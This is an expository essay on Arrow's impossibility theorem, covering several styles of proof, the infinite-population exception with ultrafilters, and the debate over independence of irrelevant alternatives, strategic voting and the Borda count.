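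Arrow was more careful about the number of people. He acknowledged that a suitable rule might exist for three people and not for two. He stated that his results "hold for any number of individuals", but gave the proof only for two to keep it simple. His statement was correct, and Tang and Lin later showed that the larger cases follow from the one he proved. If a suitable rule existed for three people, some two of them could agree always to submit the same ranking, and the result would be a suitable rule for two. The table alone doesn't cover three people, because it assumes that a single person wins each disagreement, and in a larger society the winning side may be a group.

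## The general proof and the role of decisive groups

When more than two people disagree about a pair of alternatives, the winning side may be a group. The proof for any finite society therefore starts with a group whose preference can prevail and shrinks that group until one person remains.

A group is decisive for *x* over *y* if society prefers *x* to *y* whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. A group is called decisive if this holds for every pair of alternatives, in either order. If a decisive group has only one member, that person is a dictator. By weak Pareto, the whole society is a decisive group, so every rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions has at least one.

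Cato traces the standard form of the proof to the 1963 edition of Arrow's book and to the economist Amartya Sen's work from 1970 onwards. The proof first shows that a group that prevails on one pair of alternatives is decisive for every pair, and then that a decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. Both steps assume a rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and independence.

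### From one pair to every pair

Suppose that at some profile every member of a group *G* prefers *x* to *y*, everyone else prefers *y* to *x*, and society prefers *x* to *y*. By independence, *G* wins every contest over *x* and *y* in which all the others oppose it. Now take any third alternative *z* and a profile of this kind:

- Members of *G* rank the alternatives *x*, *y*, *z*.
- Everyone else puts *y* above both *x* and *z*, and may rank *x* against *z* in any way.

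As in the two-person proof, society prefers *x* to *y* because *G*'s preference prevails on that pair, and it prefers *y* to *z* because everyone does. Society therefore prefers *x* to *z* however the people outside *G* rank those two, so *G* is decisive for *x* over *z*.

A similar profile replaces *x* instead of *y*:

- Members of *G* rank the alternatives *z*, *x*, *y*.
- Everyone else puts both *z* and *y* above *x*, and may rank *z* against *y* in any way.

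Everyone prefers *z* to *x*, and *G* is decisive for *x* over *y*, so society prefers *z* to *y*. *G* is therefore also decisive for *z* over *y*.

Each move replaces one alternative in the pair, and repeated moves reach every pair. For example, three moves lead from *x* over *y* to the reverse, going first to *x* over *z*, then to *y* over *z*, and then to *y* over *x*.

This means no group can have the last word on only one subject. A town might want the residents of a street to decide whether to plant trees there, and parents to decide what the school serves for lunch. Under Arrow's conditions, a group with the power to settle either question could settle every question, and two separate groups can't both have that power. Sen's liberal paradox concerns such limited powers, held by individuals as rights.

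### Splitting a decisive group

Let Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan be the whole society. Together they are decisive, by weak Pareto. Divide them into two pairs with these orderings:

| | Ordering |
|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Cara and Dan | *z*, *x*, *y* |

All four prefer *x* to *y*, so society does too. They disagree about *x* and *z*.

- If society prefers *x* to *z*, Ann and Ben have won a contest against everyone else. By the previous step, they are decisive.
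- If it doesn't, then *z* is at least as good as *x* for society. Since society prefers *x* to *y*, it must also prefer *z* to *y*. Only Cara and Dan prefer *z* to *y*, so they have won a contest against everyone else, and they are decisive.

A tie between *x* and *z* falls under the second case, so society can't avoid giving one pair power by declaring a draw.

Say that Ann and Ben turn out to be the decisive pair. The same argument divides them, with Cara and Dan now on the outside:

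| | Ordering |
|---|---|
| Ann | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Ben | *z*, *x*, *y* |
| Cara and Dan | *y*, *z*, *x* |

Society prefers *x* to *y* because Ann and Ben both do. If it also prefers *x* to *z*, Ann has prevailed against the other three. If it doesn't, it must prefer *z* to *y*, and then Ben has prevailed against the other three. So one of them is decisive alone, and is therefore a dictator.

The three orderings in the table are the ones that produced Arrow's voting cycle. At a profile where majority voting cycles, a rule that always returns an ordering has to let someone's preference between two alternatives prevail over everyone else's.

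The argument works for a decisive group of any size. Some of its members take Ann's place, the rest take Ben's, and everyone outside the group takes Cara and Dan's. However the group divides, one of the two parts must be decisive. In a finite society, repeated splitting ends with one decisive person. If each split halves the decisive group, a population of eight billion would need 33 rounds. The proof doesn't identify the dictator, because that depends on the rule's results at these profiles.

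The second case relies on the transitivity of ties. If only society's strict preferences have to be transitive, the splitting can stop at a group of several people, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard called an oligarchy.

### Moving one alternative up the ballots

In 1980 Salvador Barberà proved the theorem in a different way, by looking for a pivotal voter, a person who can reverse the social ranking of some pair at some profile by changing their ballot. In *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Geanakoplos (2005) simplified the proof by looking instead for a voter who can move an alternative from the bottom of the social ranking to the top.

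The proof begins with a lemma that if every voter ranks *y* either first or last, society must also rank *y* first or last, even if voters are evenly split. Suppose instead that society ranks some *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as some *z*. Now suppose every voter moves *z* above *x*. Since *y* is at one end of each ballot, voters can do this without changing how they rank *y* against *x* or *z*. By independence, society's rankings of *y* against *x* and *z* also stay the same, so by transitivity society still ranks *x* at least as high as *z*. But every voter now prefers *z* to *x*, so weak Pareto requires society to prefer *z* to *x*, a contradiction.

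At first, all four ballots rank *y* last, so society does too. Ann then moves *y* to the top of her ballot, and Ben, Cara and Dan do the same in turn. Once all four have moved it, society must rank *y* first. At every stage, each ballot has *y* either first or last, so by the lemma society never ranks it in the middle. It therefore jumps from last to first in the social ranking when one particular person, say Cara, moves it.

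| | Just before Cara's move | Just after it | Test profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | *y* first | *y* first | *y* first |
| Cara | *y* last | *y* first | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Dan | *y* last | *y* last | *y* last |
| Society | *y* last | *y* first | *x*, *y*, *z* |

In the test profile, Ann, Ben and Dan may rank *x* against *z* in any way. Everyone ranks *x* against *y* as they did just before Cara's move, when society put *y* last, so society prefers *x* to *y*. Everyone ranks *y* against *z* as they did just after her move, when society put *y* first, so society prefers *y* to *z*. By transitivity, society prefers *x* to *z*, as Cara does, however the other three rank them. The same argument applies to every pair that doesn't include *y*, so Cara dictates the social ranking of each of those pairs.

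For a pair that does include *y*, such as *x* and *y*, repeating the procedure with *z* moving up the ballots identifies someone who dictates the ranking of *x* and *y*. That person must be Cara, because society's ranking of *x* and *y* changed when she moved *y* and nobody else changed their ballot.

Under majority voting among five people, the swing voter is whoever is third to move *y* to the top. Under a rule that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, the same person tips the result regardless of the order in which the ballots change, because a society can have only one dictator.

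Cato points out that a pivotal voter has influence over a particular pair at a particular profile, while a decisive voter has it at every profile. A proof based on pivotal voters first identifies a voter and then establishes how far that voter's power extends. Cato's 2013 proof takes the same approach with decisive groups, first showing that the smallest decisive group for any pair has one member, and then that this member is the same for every pair. Ken-ichi Inada made a similar argument in 1954.

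### Proofs that start from the cycle

Teachers often introduce Arrow's theorem with the majority cycle and then prove it by other means. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) uses a cycle in the proof itself. For any rule that satisfies weak Pareto and independence and has no dictator, it constructs a profile at which the rule produces a cycle. The procedure assumes that ballots contain no ties.

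By independence, a rule decides each pair of alternatives using only people's rankings of that pair. If the rule always returns an ordering, weak Pareto then forces it to treat all pairs alike, so the same side wins whenever the same people are on each side. This property is called neutrality. With three people, the remaining rules differ only in whether each person wins when the other two are on the opposite side. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules, out of more than 10¹⁶⁸ ways to assign a strict ranking to each of the 216 profiles.

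| Who can win alone against the other two | Number of rules | What society does |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | Follows the majority |
| One person | 3 | Copies that person |
| Two people | 3 | Contradicts the third person unless all three agree |
| Everybody | 1 | Follows the minority unless all three agree |

The majority and minority rules both produce a cycle at Arrow's profile of three voters. Now consider a rule under which persons 2 and 3 can each win alone. Let person 1 rank the alternatives *z*, *y*, *x*, person 2 *y*, *z*, *x*, and person 3 *z*, *x*, *y*. Only person 3 prefers *x* to *y*, only person 2 prefers *y* to *z*, and everyone prefers *z* to *x*. Society therefore prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, which is a cycle. The same argument with the people relabelled rules out the other two rules of this kind, so only the three dictatorships remain.

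There are 128 rules to check for four people and more than two billion for six, so larger societies need a general argument. D'Antoni looked for a smallest winning group, one that beats everyone else but contains no smaller group that can. Suppose this group is Ann and Ben, with the orderings from the last splitting table. Society prefers *x* to *y* because Ann and Ben win together. Ben prefers *z* to *y* but can't win alone, so society prefers *y* to *z*. Ann can't win alone either, so society prefers *z* to *x*, which completes a cycle. D'Antoni reached this cycle by supposing that neither wins alone, whereas the standard proof uses the same profile to show that one of them must.

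If the smallest winning group is one person who isn't a dictator, some group without that person can also win. If only that person prefers *x* to *y*, only the group prefers *y* to *z*, and everyone prefers *z* to *x*, the result is again a cycle.

For majority voting among seven people, the smallest winning groups have four members. If one member of such a group takes Ann's place and the other three take Ben's, the contests are decided 4 to 3, 4 to 3 and 6 to 1. D'Antoni also generated a rule for seven people at random, one of 2⁶³ possibilities. Under that rule person 5 could win alone, but persons 4 and 7 could also win together, which is enough for a cycle.

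The method also works when ballots contain ties, as Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, showed. They proved in addition that some profile produces a cycle through all the alternatives, however many there are. This is a stronger conclusion, because a cycle among three alternatives may leave a fourth that beats them all. For three people voting by majority on four alternatives, their construction gives these ballots:

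| | Ordering |
|---|---|
| Voter 1 | *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Voter 2 | *z*, *w*, *y*, *x* |
| Voter 3 | *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* |

The majority prefers *w* to *x*, *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *w*, so every alternative loses to another.

### A geometric proof and a proof from single profiles

In 1993 Yuliy Baryshnikov proved Arrow's theorem with advanced tools from topology, the study of properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol (2026), in *A combinatorial topology approach to Arrow's impossibility theorem*, found a version of the proof that needs little more than counting. This version covers two people, three alternatives and rankings without ties. They extended the result to larger cases separately.

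They represented each of the six rankings as a triangle whose corners are the ranking's three pairwise preferences. For example, the triangle for the ranking *x*, *y*, *z* has the corners "*x* over *y*", "*y* over *z*" and "*x* over *z*". Two triangles share an edge if their rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring alternatives. Joined along these edges, the six triangles form a short tube. The opening at each end is a triangle whose corners form one of the two possible cycles. One opening has the corners "*x* over *y*", "*y* over *z*" and "*z* over *x*", and the other has the three opposite preferences.

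The 36 profiles form a larger shape with four holes. A rule that satisfies independence maps each corner of this shape to a corner of the band, and if society always has an ordering, the rule maps every triangle to a triangle and never to a hole. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol then used a theorem about winding numbers, which count how many times a closed path goes round, and found that the winding number here is zero. Together with weak Pareto, this means the rule must always return the ranking of the same one of the two people. The same theorem underlies results about tasks that networks of computers cannot coordinate.

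In *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026) used a related model to restate Arrow's theorem as a claim about whether a surface has a consistent clockwise direction. They offered this as a translation of the theorem, not an independent proof.

In *Dictatorial profiles* (October 2026), Bonifacio defined dictatorship for single profiles. A profile is dictatorial for a rule if society's ranking matches someone's ballot and no one whose ballot differs from that ranking could change it alone. A rule can have such a profile without having a dictator. For example, under any rule that satisfies weak Pareto, a profile in which everyone submits the same ballot is dictatorial. But Bonifacio proved that if every profile is dictatorial and the number of people is finite, the rule has a dictator. This part of the proof uses neither weak Pareto nor independence.

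Bonifacio uses those two conditions to show that every profile must be dictatorial. Suppose society ranks the alternatives *x*, *y*, *z* at a profile where nobody submitted that ranking. Each voter is then given a new ballot, made by cutting the social ranking between any two adjacent alternatives that the voter originally ranked the other way round, and putting the pieces in reverse order.

| Original ballot | Social ranking, cut into pieces | New ballot |
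|---|---|---|
| *y*, *x*, *z* | *x* / *y*, *z* | *y*, *z*, *x* |
| *x*, *z*, *y* | *x*, *y* / *z* | *z*, *x*, *y* |
| *z*, *y*, *x* | *x* / *y* / *z* | *z*, *y*, *x* |

The two remaining ballots, *y*, *z*, *x* and *z*, *x*, *y*, stay as they are. Nobody has changed their ranking of *x* against *y* or of *y* against *z*, so by independence society still ranks *x*, *y*, *z*. But every ballot now puts *z* above *x*, so society's ranking of *x* above *z* contradicts a unanimous preference. A longer argument covers profiles where somebody submitted the social ranking but a person with a different ballot could overturn it.

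The table also implies that when ballots and social rankings contain no ties, a rule that satisfies weak Pareto and independence must always return a ranking that some voter submitted.

Computers have checked general proofs as well as the two-person case. In 2009, Tobias Nipkow wrote out two of Geanakoplos's proofs in Isabelle, a program that verifies every logical step.

### Infinite populations and invisible dictators

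Both general proofs fail if the society is infinite. Splitting a decisive group may never reach a single person, and moving *y* up the ballots one person at a time may never reach the last ballot. This exception matters to economists because they sometimes model a very large population as infinite. Blau had found that an infinite society can have a rule that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, and Cato notes that Peter Fishburn published a formal treatment in 1970.

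The decisive groups under such a rule have a definite structure. If a rule satisfies every condition except perhaps non-dictatorship, then:

- The whole society is decisive, and the empty group is not.
- Any group that contains a decisive group is decisive.
- If two groups are decisive, so is their overlap, the group of people who belong to both.
- When society divides into two groups, exactly one of them is decisive.

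A collection of groups with these properties is an ultrafilter. In a society of Ann, Ben and Cara, one ultrafilter consists of the groups that contain Ann: Ann alone, Ann and Ben, Ann and Cara, and all three. Under majority voting, the winning groups are any two people and all three. These groups are not an ultrafilter, because the group of Ann and Ben wins and so does the group of Ben and Cara, but Ben, the only person in both, does not win alone.

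Weak Pareto makes the whole society decisive, and the splitting step shows that when society is divided into two groups, one of them is decisive. Cato used a single profile to prove the overlap property, which says that if *G* and *H* are decisive groups, the group of people who belong to both is also decisive.

| | Ordering |
|---|---|
| Members of both | *x*, *z*, *y* |
| Members of *G* only | *y*, *x*, *z* |
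| Members of *H* only | *z*, *y*, *x* |
| Everyone else | *y*, *z*, *x* |

Everyone in the decisive group *G* prefers *x* to *z*, and everyone in the decisive group *H* prefers *z* to *y*, so society prefers *x* to *z* and *z* to *y*, and therefore *x* to *y*. Only the people in both groups prefer *x* to *y*. Society adopts their preference even though everyone else prefers *y* to *x*, so they are a decisive group themselves. At least one person must belong to both groups, since otherwise society would prefer *x* to *y* when everyone prefers *y* to *x*.

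In a finite society, every ultrafilter consists of all the groups that contain one particular person, the dictator. An infinite society also allows ultrafilters in which no finite group is decisive. If the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can choose such an ultrafilter and let society rank *x* at least as high as *y* exactly when the people who do so form one of its groups. The overlap property makes the social ranking transitive. The rule satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and it has no dictator because no single person is decisive.

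Nobody could run an election this way. Either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered people must be decisive, but Arrow's conditions don't determine which, and the same choice comes up for every other division of the society. Mathematicians prove that suitable ultrafilters exist using the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them.

Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann argued in 1972 that the escape from dictatorship is also less attractive than it looks. If we divide an infinite population into a hundred groups of equal size, the splitting step shows that one of them is decisive, so one percent of the people can overrule all the others. With a million groups, one millionth of the people can do so. Kirman and Sondermann described the ever smaller decisive groups as closing in on an "invisible dictator", a limit that a mathematician could add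 to the society but that is not one of the actual people.

Bonifacio found that with finitely many alternatives and no ties, every profile is still dictatorial in an infinite society, meaning that the social ranking matches somebody's ballot, even when there is no dictator. With three alternatives, ballots divide people into at most six groups, one for each ranking. Because the decisive groups form an ultrafilter, exactly one of these groups is decisive, and society adopts its ranking. At another profile people divide differently, and the decisive group may have other members, so no one person's ballot matches the social ranking at every profile.

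## What independence of irrelevant alternatives means and whether to require it

Part of the controversy over independence of irrelevant alternatives is about what it means, because economists have used the name for at least three different requirements.

### Three conditions with one name

| Condition | What changes | What must not change |
|---|---|---|
| Choice condition | People's preferences about alternatives outside a set *S* | Society's choice from *S* |
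| Pairwise condition | Any preferences except those between *x* and *y* | Society's ranking of *x* and *y* |
| Deletion condition | The list of alternatives, which loses one member while everyone's preferences stay the same | Society's ranking of the alternatives that remain |

The choice condition is Arrow's Condition 3 of 1950. Modern statements of the theorem use the pairwise condition, which is what economists now usually mean by "independence".

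These two conditions are equivalent only under a further assumption, which Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, call menu independence. Society must have one ranking of all the alternatives and use it whichever of them are available. Arrow built this assumption into his framework without listing it as a condition. The assumption isn't obviously true even of one person. In an example from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would take that same apple if there were two.

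### Arrow's rank-order example

Arrow argued for his condition in 1950 by showing what can happen under the Borda count, which violates it. Two voters rank four candidates in the order *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and a third ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*. A candidate earns 4 points for each first place, 3 for each second, 2 for each third and 1 for each fourth.

| | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
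| All four candidates stand | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| *y* withdraws, and places earn 3, 2 and 1 points | 7 | – | 7 | 4 |
| All four stand, but every voter puts *y* last | 10 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

With all four candidates running, *x* beats *z* by 10 points to 8. If *y* withdraws, *x* and *z* tie at 7. Arrow found this unacceptable, especially since all three voters rank *y* below *x*.

The philosopher Bengt Hansson objected in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another. Condition 3 compares two sets of preferences over the same alternatives, but in this example the voters' preferences stay the same and a candidate is removed. The same is true of Arrow's other example, in which a candidate dies after the votes are cast.

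We can repair the rank-order example by keeping *y* in the race and having every voter move *y* to the bottom of the ballot, as in the last row of the table. Now *x* and *z* tie at 10, although no voter has changed how they rank *x* against *z*, so the Borda count does violate the pairwise condition. Arrow's framework has a fixed set of candidates, so throughout *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) likewise represents a candidate who doesn't run as one whom everybody ranks last.

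In 1991, Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended Arrow against the charge that he was confused. They argued that he had in mind a stronger condition, which they called regularity. Regularity implies independence, but Arrow could not state it formally because his model had no way to distinguish it from independence.

The example of the dead candidate leads to Condition 3. Suppose two electorates differ only in where they rank the dead candidate. Once officials cross out the name, as Arrow wanted, the two sets of ballots are identical, so the winner must be the same.

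But officials could cross out the name and still use the Borda count, by adding up the points afresh for the survivors. What Arrow disliked in the rank-order example was that a fresh count may disagree with the old one. They could avoid that too, by counting once over all four candidates and keeping the result whoever drops out. Each method satisfies one of the conditions and fails the others:

| | Choice condition | Deletion condition | Pairwise condition |
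|---|---|---|---|
| Count afresh among those available | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Count once, over all four | Fails | Holds | Fails |

A rule that satisfies both the choice condition and the deletion condition must satisfy the pairwise condition. If every alternative except *x* and *y* is removed, society's ranking of the two does not change, by the deletion condition, and it depends only on how people rank *x* against *y*, by the choice condition. So Arrow's two examples justify the pairwise condition if one accepts both, but someone persuaded by only one can keep a form of the Borda count.

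The confusion persists in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025), which defines independence by the pairwise condition and then treats it as equivalent to requiring that the ranking of the remaining candidates stay the same when one candidate is removed from every ballot. That requirement implies the pairwise condition, by the argument just given, but the converse holds only if something connects the rule for four candidates with the rule for three. For example, a rule that copies voter 1's ranking when there are four candidates and voter 2's when there are three satisfies the pairwise condition in both cases, yet a candidate's withdrawal can reverse its ranking of the remaining three.

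### Observability, and a society that loses its wine

In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow gave a different reason for the condition. He approved of Bergson's judging welfare from indifference maps, which record the combinations of goods a person finds equally good, because the maps describe behaviour that one could in principle observe. He wrote that independence takes the demand for observability one step further, since one could ideally observe everybody's preferences among the alternatives available to society, but not preferences about unavailable ones.

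This argument supports less than Arrow needed because, as Hansson pointed out, it concerns one given set of feasible alternatives, while the choice condition covers every set. When four candidates are standing, voters' opinions of all four are equally observable, but the pairwise condition still forbids using opinions of *y* to compare *x* with *z*.

The book also gives an example about fairness. A society has only bread and wine and has divided them in a way everyone considers fair, with wine-lovers getting more wine and less bread than abstainers. Then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow asked whether the wine-lovers now deserve more than an equal share of the bread. He thought not, because tastes for things nobody can have should not affect the division of what remains, and he acknowledged that this was a value judgement.

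Many people would agree with him about the bread. But the preferences being ignored here are again about something unavailable, so the case supports the choice condition and gives no reason to ignore *y* when *y* is available. Arrow was also asking whether a frustrated taste gives a person a claim to compensation. Such a taste might matter for another reason, as evidence of how much the person has at stake in the remaining choice.

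Peitler and Schlag make this point with an example that the economist David Pearce published in 2021. Somebody must choose between *x* and *y* for five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer *x*, because it gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth prefers *y*, because it would cure an illness that will otherwise kill the child. The children's rankings of *x* and *y* show only a four-to-one majority for *x*.

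Arrow's condition does not force anyone to choose *x*. A rule may treat this pair of alternatives specially because of what they involve, and always put *y* first when the preferences divide this way. But it can't use the children's other preferences to determine that the fifth child has much more at stake. Peitler and Schlag add four further alternatives, which are conceivable but not available. In each, one of the first four children dies and the others get 1,001 toys. Compared with such an outcome, the difference between 1,000 toys and 1,001 is tiny for each of those four. The children's preferences over the added alternatives could reveal this, but independence forbids using that information to rank *x* and *y*.

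### Strategic voting and spoilers

A voting system may give people a reason to lie about their preferences. Under the Borda count, a voter whose favourite is narrowly losing can sometimes make the favourite win by ranking the leading rival last instead of second. The method's supporters knew this. Ramon Lull proposed it in the thirteenth century, and Nicholas of Cusa recommended it in the fifteenth for electing Holy Roman Emperors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both advised voters to swear an oath of honesty first. Borda is said to have answered the complaint by saying that his scheme was for honest people.

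Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that the problem is general. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule picks a single winner for every possible profile, and at least three candidates can win, then either one voter always determines the winner or at some profile a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ballot.

The connection with independence is close. Suppose one voter can change the winner from *x* to *y* by rearranging a ballot without changing the order of *x* and *y* on it.

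- If the voter prefers *y* to *x*, then someone whose honest ballot is the original one gains by submitting the rearranged one.
- If the voter prefers *x* to *y*, then someone whose honest ballot is the rearranged one gains by submitting the original.

Either way, someone has a reason to lie, so if a voting rule never rewards lying, such rearrangements can't change its result. One proof of the theorem uses this fact to build a social ranking from the voting rule. The ranking places *x* above *y* if *x* wins when both are moved to the top of every ballot, with their order on each ballot unchanged. If the rule never rewards lying, this ranking satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so by Arrow's theorem there is a dictator.

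The political scientist Iain McLean concluded that voting methods ought to satisfy independence, since without it they are grossly open to manipulation. But the theorem weakens this argument too. If every rule of this kind without a dictator sometimes rewards lying, insisting on independence cannot eliminate lying. One can still ask which rules reward it least, but the theorem does not show how often a lie would help the voter or how hard it would be to find. The argument also applies only where people submit ballots. An economist who already knows people's preferences and wants to know which policy is better for them does not have to worry about false ballots.

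Maskin has offered another defence, which is that independence prevents vote splitting. He illustrates it with three candidates from the Republican primaries of 2016:

| | 40% of voters | 25% of voters | 35% of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Trump | Rubio | Kasich |
| Second choice | Kasich | Kasich | Trump |
| Third choice | Rubio | Trump | Rubio |

Under plurality rule, which counts only first choices, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% of the voters prefer Kasich to him. Now suppose the middle group moves Rubio from first place to last, so that its order is Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Kasich then has 60% of the first choices, and almost any sensible rule would put him ahead of Trump. No voter has changed how they rank Kasich against Trump, so any such rule that satisfies independence must also put Kasich ahead in the original election.

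### Nader's voters and two baskets of fruit

The political theorist Gerry Mackie argued in 2003 that defenders of independence take advantage of an ambiguity in the word "irrelevant". In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush and Al Gore were the main candidates, and Ralph Nader also ran. Independence implies that a comparison of Gore with Bush should not depend on how voters would rank either of them against Abraham Lincoln, which seems right because Lincoln was not running. But it also implies that the comparison should not depend on what voters thought of Nader, who was on the ballot and therefore relevant in any ordinary sense.

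Maskin uses the same election to argue for independence, since Nader took enough votes from Gore to let Bush win. The two arguments are compatible. Plurality rule goes wrong because it ignores how Nader's voters rank Gore and Bush. A rule based on full rankings can take this into account without ignoring where voters rank Nader.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2007 that some judgements of fairness need information that independence excludes. In his example, Ann and Bob divide some fruit, and somebody proposes moving one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann.

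| | Ann has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, the status quo | 10 apples, 2 oranges | 3 apples, 11 oranges |
| *T*, after the transfer | 11 apples, 3 oranges | 2 apples, 10 oranges |

Each of them always wants more fruit, so Ann prefers *T* and Bob prefers *S*. Economists call a division envy-free if nobody would rather have somebody else's share. Whether *S* or *T* is envy-free depends on how the two people like apples compared with oranges:

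- Ann and Bob may both find the two baskets in *S* equally good, and agree that Bob has the worse basket in *T*. Then *S* is envy-free and *T* is not.
- They may instead find the two baskets in *T* equally good, and agree that Ann has the worse basket in *S*. Then *T* is envy-free and *S* is not.

Other things being equal, a society that cares about envy will keep the status quo in one case and make the transfer in the other. Independence rules this out, because Ann's and Bob's preferences between *S* and *T* are the same in both cases.

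Fleurbaey proposed a condition called weak independence instead, which he credited to Hansson and to Elisha Pazner. It lets society's ranking of two alternatives depend on how people rank them and on which other alternatives each person finds exactly as good as one of the two. A rule may then treat the two fruit cases differently, because Ann and Bob would each be just as happy if they swapped baskets in *S* in one case but not in the other. Fleurbaey described social welfare functions that satisfy weak independence and the rest of Arrow's conditions.

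They require knowing how people would feel about a swap that nobody has proposed, which Arrow's observability argument would exclude. But indifference maps contain this kind of information, and Arrow had approved of Bergson's use of such maps.

### Counting the alternatives in between

Independence also prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people feel. Rankings do not measure strength of feeling directly, but the number of alternatives that a voter places between *x* and *y* may give some evidence of it. In *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, Donald Saari, a mathematician and a leading defender of the Borda count, proposed a condition that lets society's ranking of *x* and *y* depend on this number as well as on which of the two each voter prefers. Saari's own reason was that independence makes a rule unable to tell whether voters' preferences are transitive.

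The Borda count satisfies the weaker condition. A ballot that ranks *x* above *y* gives *x* one more point than *y*, plus another point for each alternative between them. Saari found that no other positional method (one that awards points for places on the ballot) satisfies this condition together with weak Pareto and equal treatment of voters.

Maskin calls the same condition modified independence and gives a statistical argument for it. Suppose an observer has no reason to expect one alternative to be better than another. A voter's utilities for the three alternatives are 10, 6 and 1, but the observer doesn't know which belongs to which. If *z* is between *x* and *y* on the ballot, then *x* and *y* have 10 and 1, a gap of 9. If *z* is last the gap is 4, and if *z* is first it is 5. For any three utilities, the gap between *x* and *y* is largest when *z* separates them, so it is also larger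 on average. Maskin shows that the observer can infer nothing more about the size of the gap without knowing more about the utilities. The inference holds only on average, because a particular voter may place *z* between two alternatives that are almost equally good.

Two electorates that differ only in where one group puts *z* show the effect on the Borda count:

| | 45% of voters | 55% of voters | Points per 100 voters |
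|---|---|---|---|
| First electorate | *x*, *z*, *y* | *y*, *x*, *z* | *x* 245, *y* 210, *z* 145 |
| Second electorate | *x*, *y*, *z* | *y*, *x*, *z* | *y* 255, *x* 245, *z* 100 |

Each voter ranks *x* against *y* the same way in both electorates, yet *x* wins one election and *y* the other, which violates independence. Modified independence allows this because 45% of the voters rank *z* between *x* and *y* in one electorate but not the other.

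Modified independence still excludes plurality rule. In the primary example, the middle group moves Rubio from the top of the ballot to the bottom. He is never between Kasich and Trump, so the social ranking of those two must not change, but under plurality rule it does. Maskin shows that instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices, fails for much the same reason.

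His main theorem is that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified independence and unrestricted domain together with these conditions:

- **Anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness:** as in May's theorem on majority rule, the rule treats all voters alike, treats all alternatives alike and responds positively to votes.
- **Ranking consistency:** if several separate groups of voters each produce the same social ranking without ties, the alternative at the top of it also comes first when the groups vote together.
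- **Continuity:** very small changes in the shares of voters do not make the result jump from a win for *x* to a win for *y* without passing through a tie.

Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship then follow. Arrow's voting cycle shows why the Borda count has equal steps between ranks. Suppose a third of the voters rank the alternatives *x*, *y*, *z*, a third *y*, *z*, *x*, and a third *z*, *x*, *y*. Society must rank *x* and *y* as tied. If it put *x* above *y*, neutrality and anonymity would require it to put *y* above *z* and *z* above *x* as well, which is a cycle. Two thirds of the voters rank *x* immediately above *y*, while the other third rank *y* above *x* with *z* in between. So two voters who put *x* one place ahead exactly balance one voter who puts *y* two places ahead, as they do under the Borda count.

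Maskin assumed a continuum of voters, none of whom is indifferent between any two alternatives, and asked whether his result would hold for finite electorates. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) shows that it does if one replaces continuity with a condition suited to finite numbers. This condition requires that a small change in voters' preferences not change the outcome too much.

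With more than three candidates, much weaker assumptions are enough. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proved that for a finite electorate and an unrestricted domain, only three rules satisfy modified independence, anonymity and neutrality. These are the Borda count, the reverse Borda count, and always declaring a tie between all candidates. Weak Pareto eliminates the last two. Saari had thought that some hybrids also qualified, such as choosing the candidate who beats every other by majority and using the Borda count when there is none. When used to rank four or more candidates, these hybrids treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, so Gendler's theorem excludes them. For three candidates, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules that satisfy modified independence and other reasonable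 conditions but are far from the Borda count.

### Is the Borda count worth the price?

Maskin's own example contains the standard objection. In the first of the two electorates, the Borda count elects *x* even though 55% of the voters put *y* first. A supporter of the Borda count can answer that *x* is nobody's last choice, while 45% of the voters put *y* last.

The objection that *x* wins only because *z* is running is harder to answer. If *z* withdrew, *y* would win by 55% to 45%. Maskin's definition doesn't count *z* as a spoiler, because he uses that word only for candidates who take first-place votes from someone, and nobody ranks *z* first. But Arrow complained about this kind of dependence in his rank-order example. Modified independence rules out the kind of spoiler that troubles plurality elections but still allows the dependence Arrow complained about.

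Saari and the philosopher Mathias Risse have debated the matter at length. Risse defends Copeland's method, which ranks candidates by how many others they beat in majority contests and would elect *y* here. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) describes their dispute as one between majority rule and compromise. It examines how far the winner's total utility can fall short of the best candidate's when voters choose with some randomness. Both methods have much better guarantees than plurality rule, which is a reason to prefer either to plurality but does not settle the dispute.

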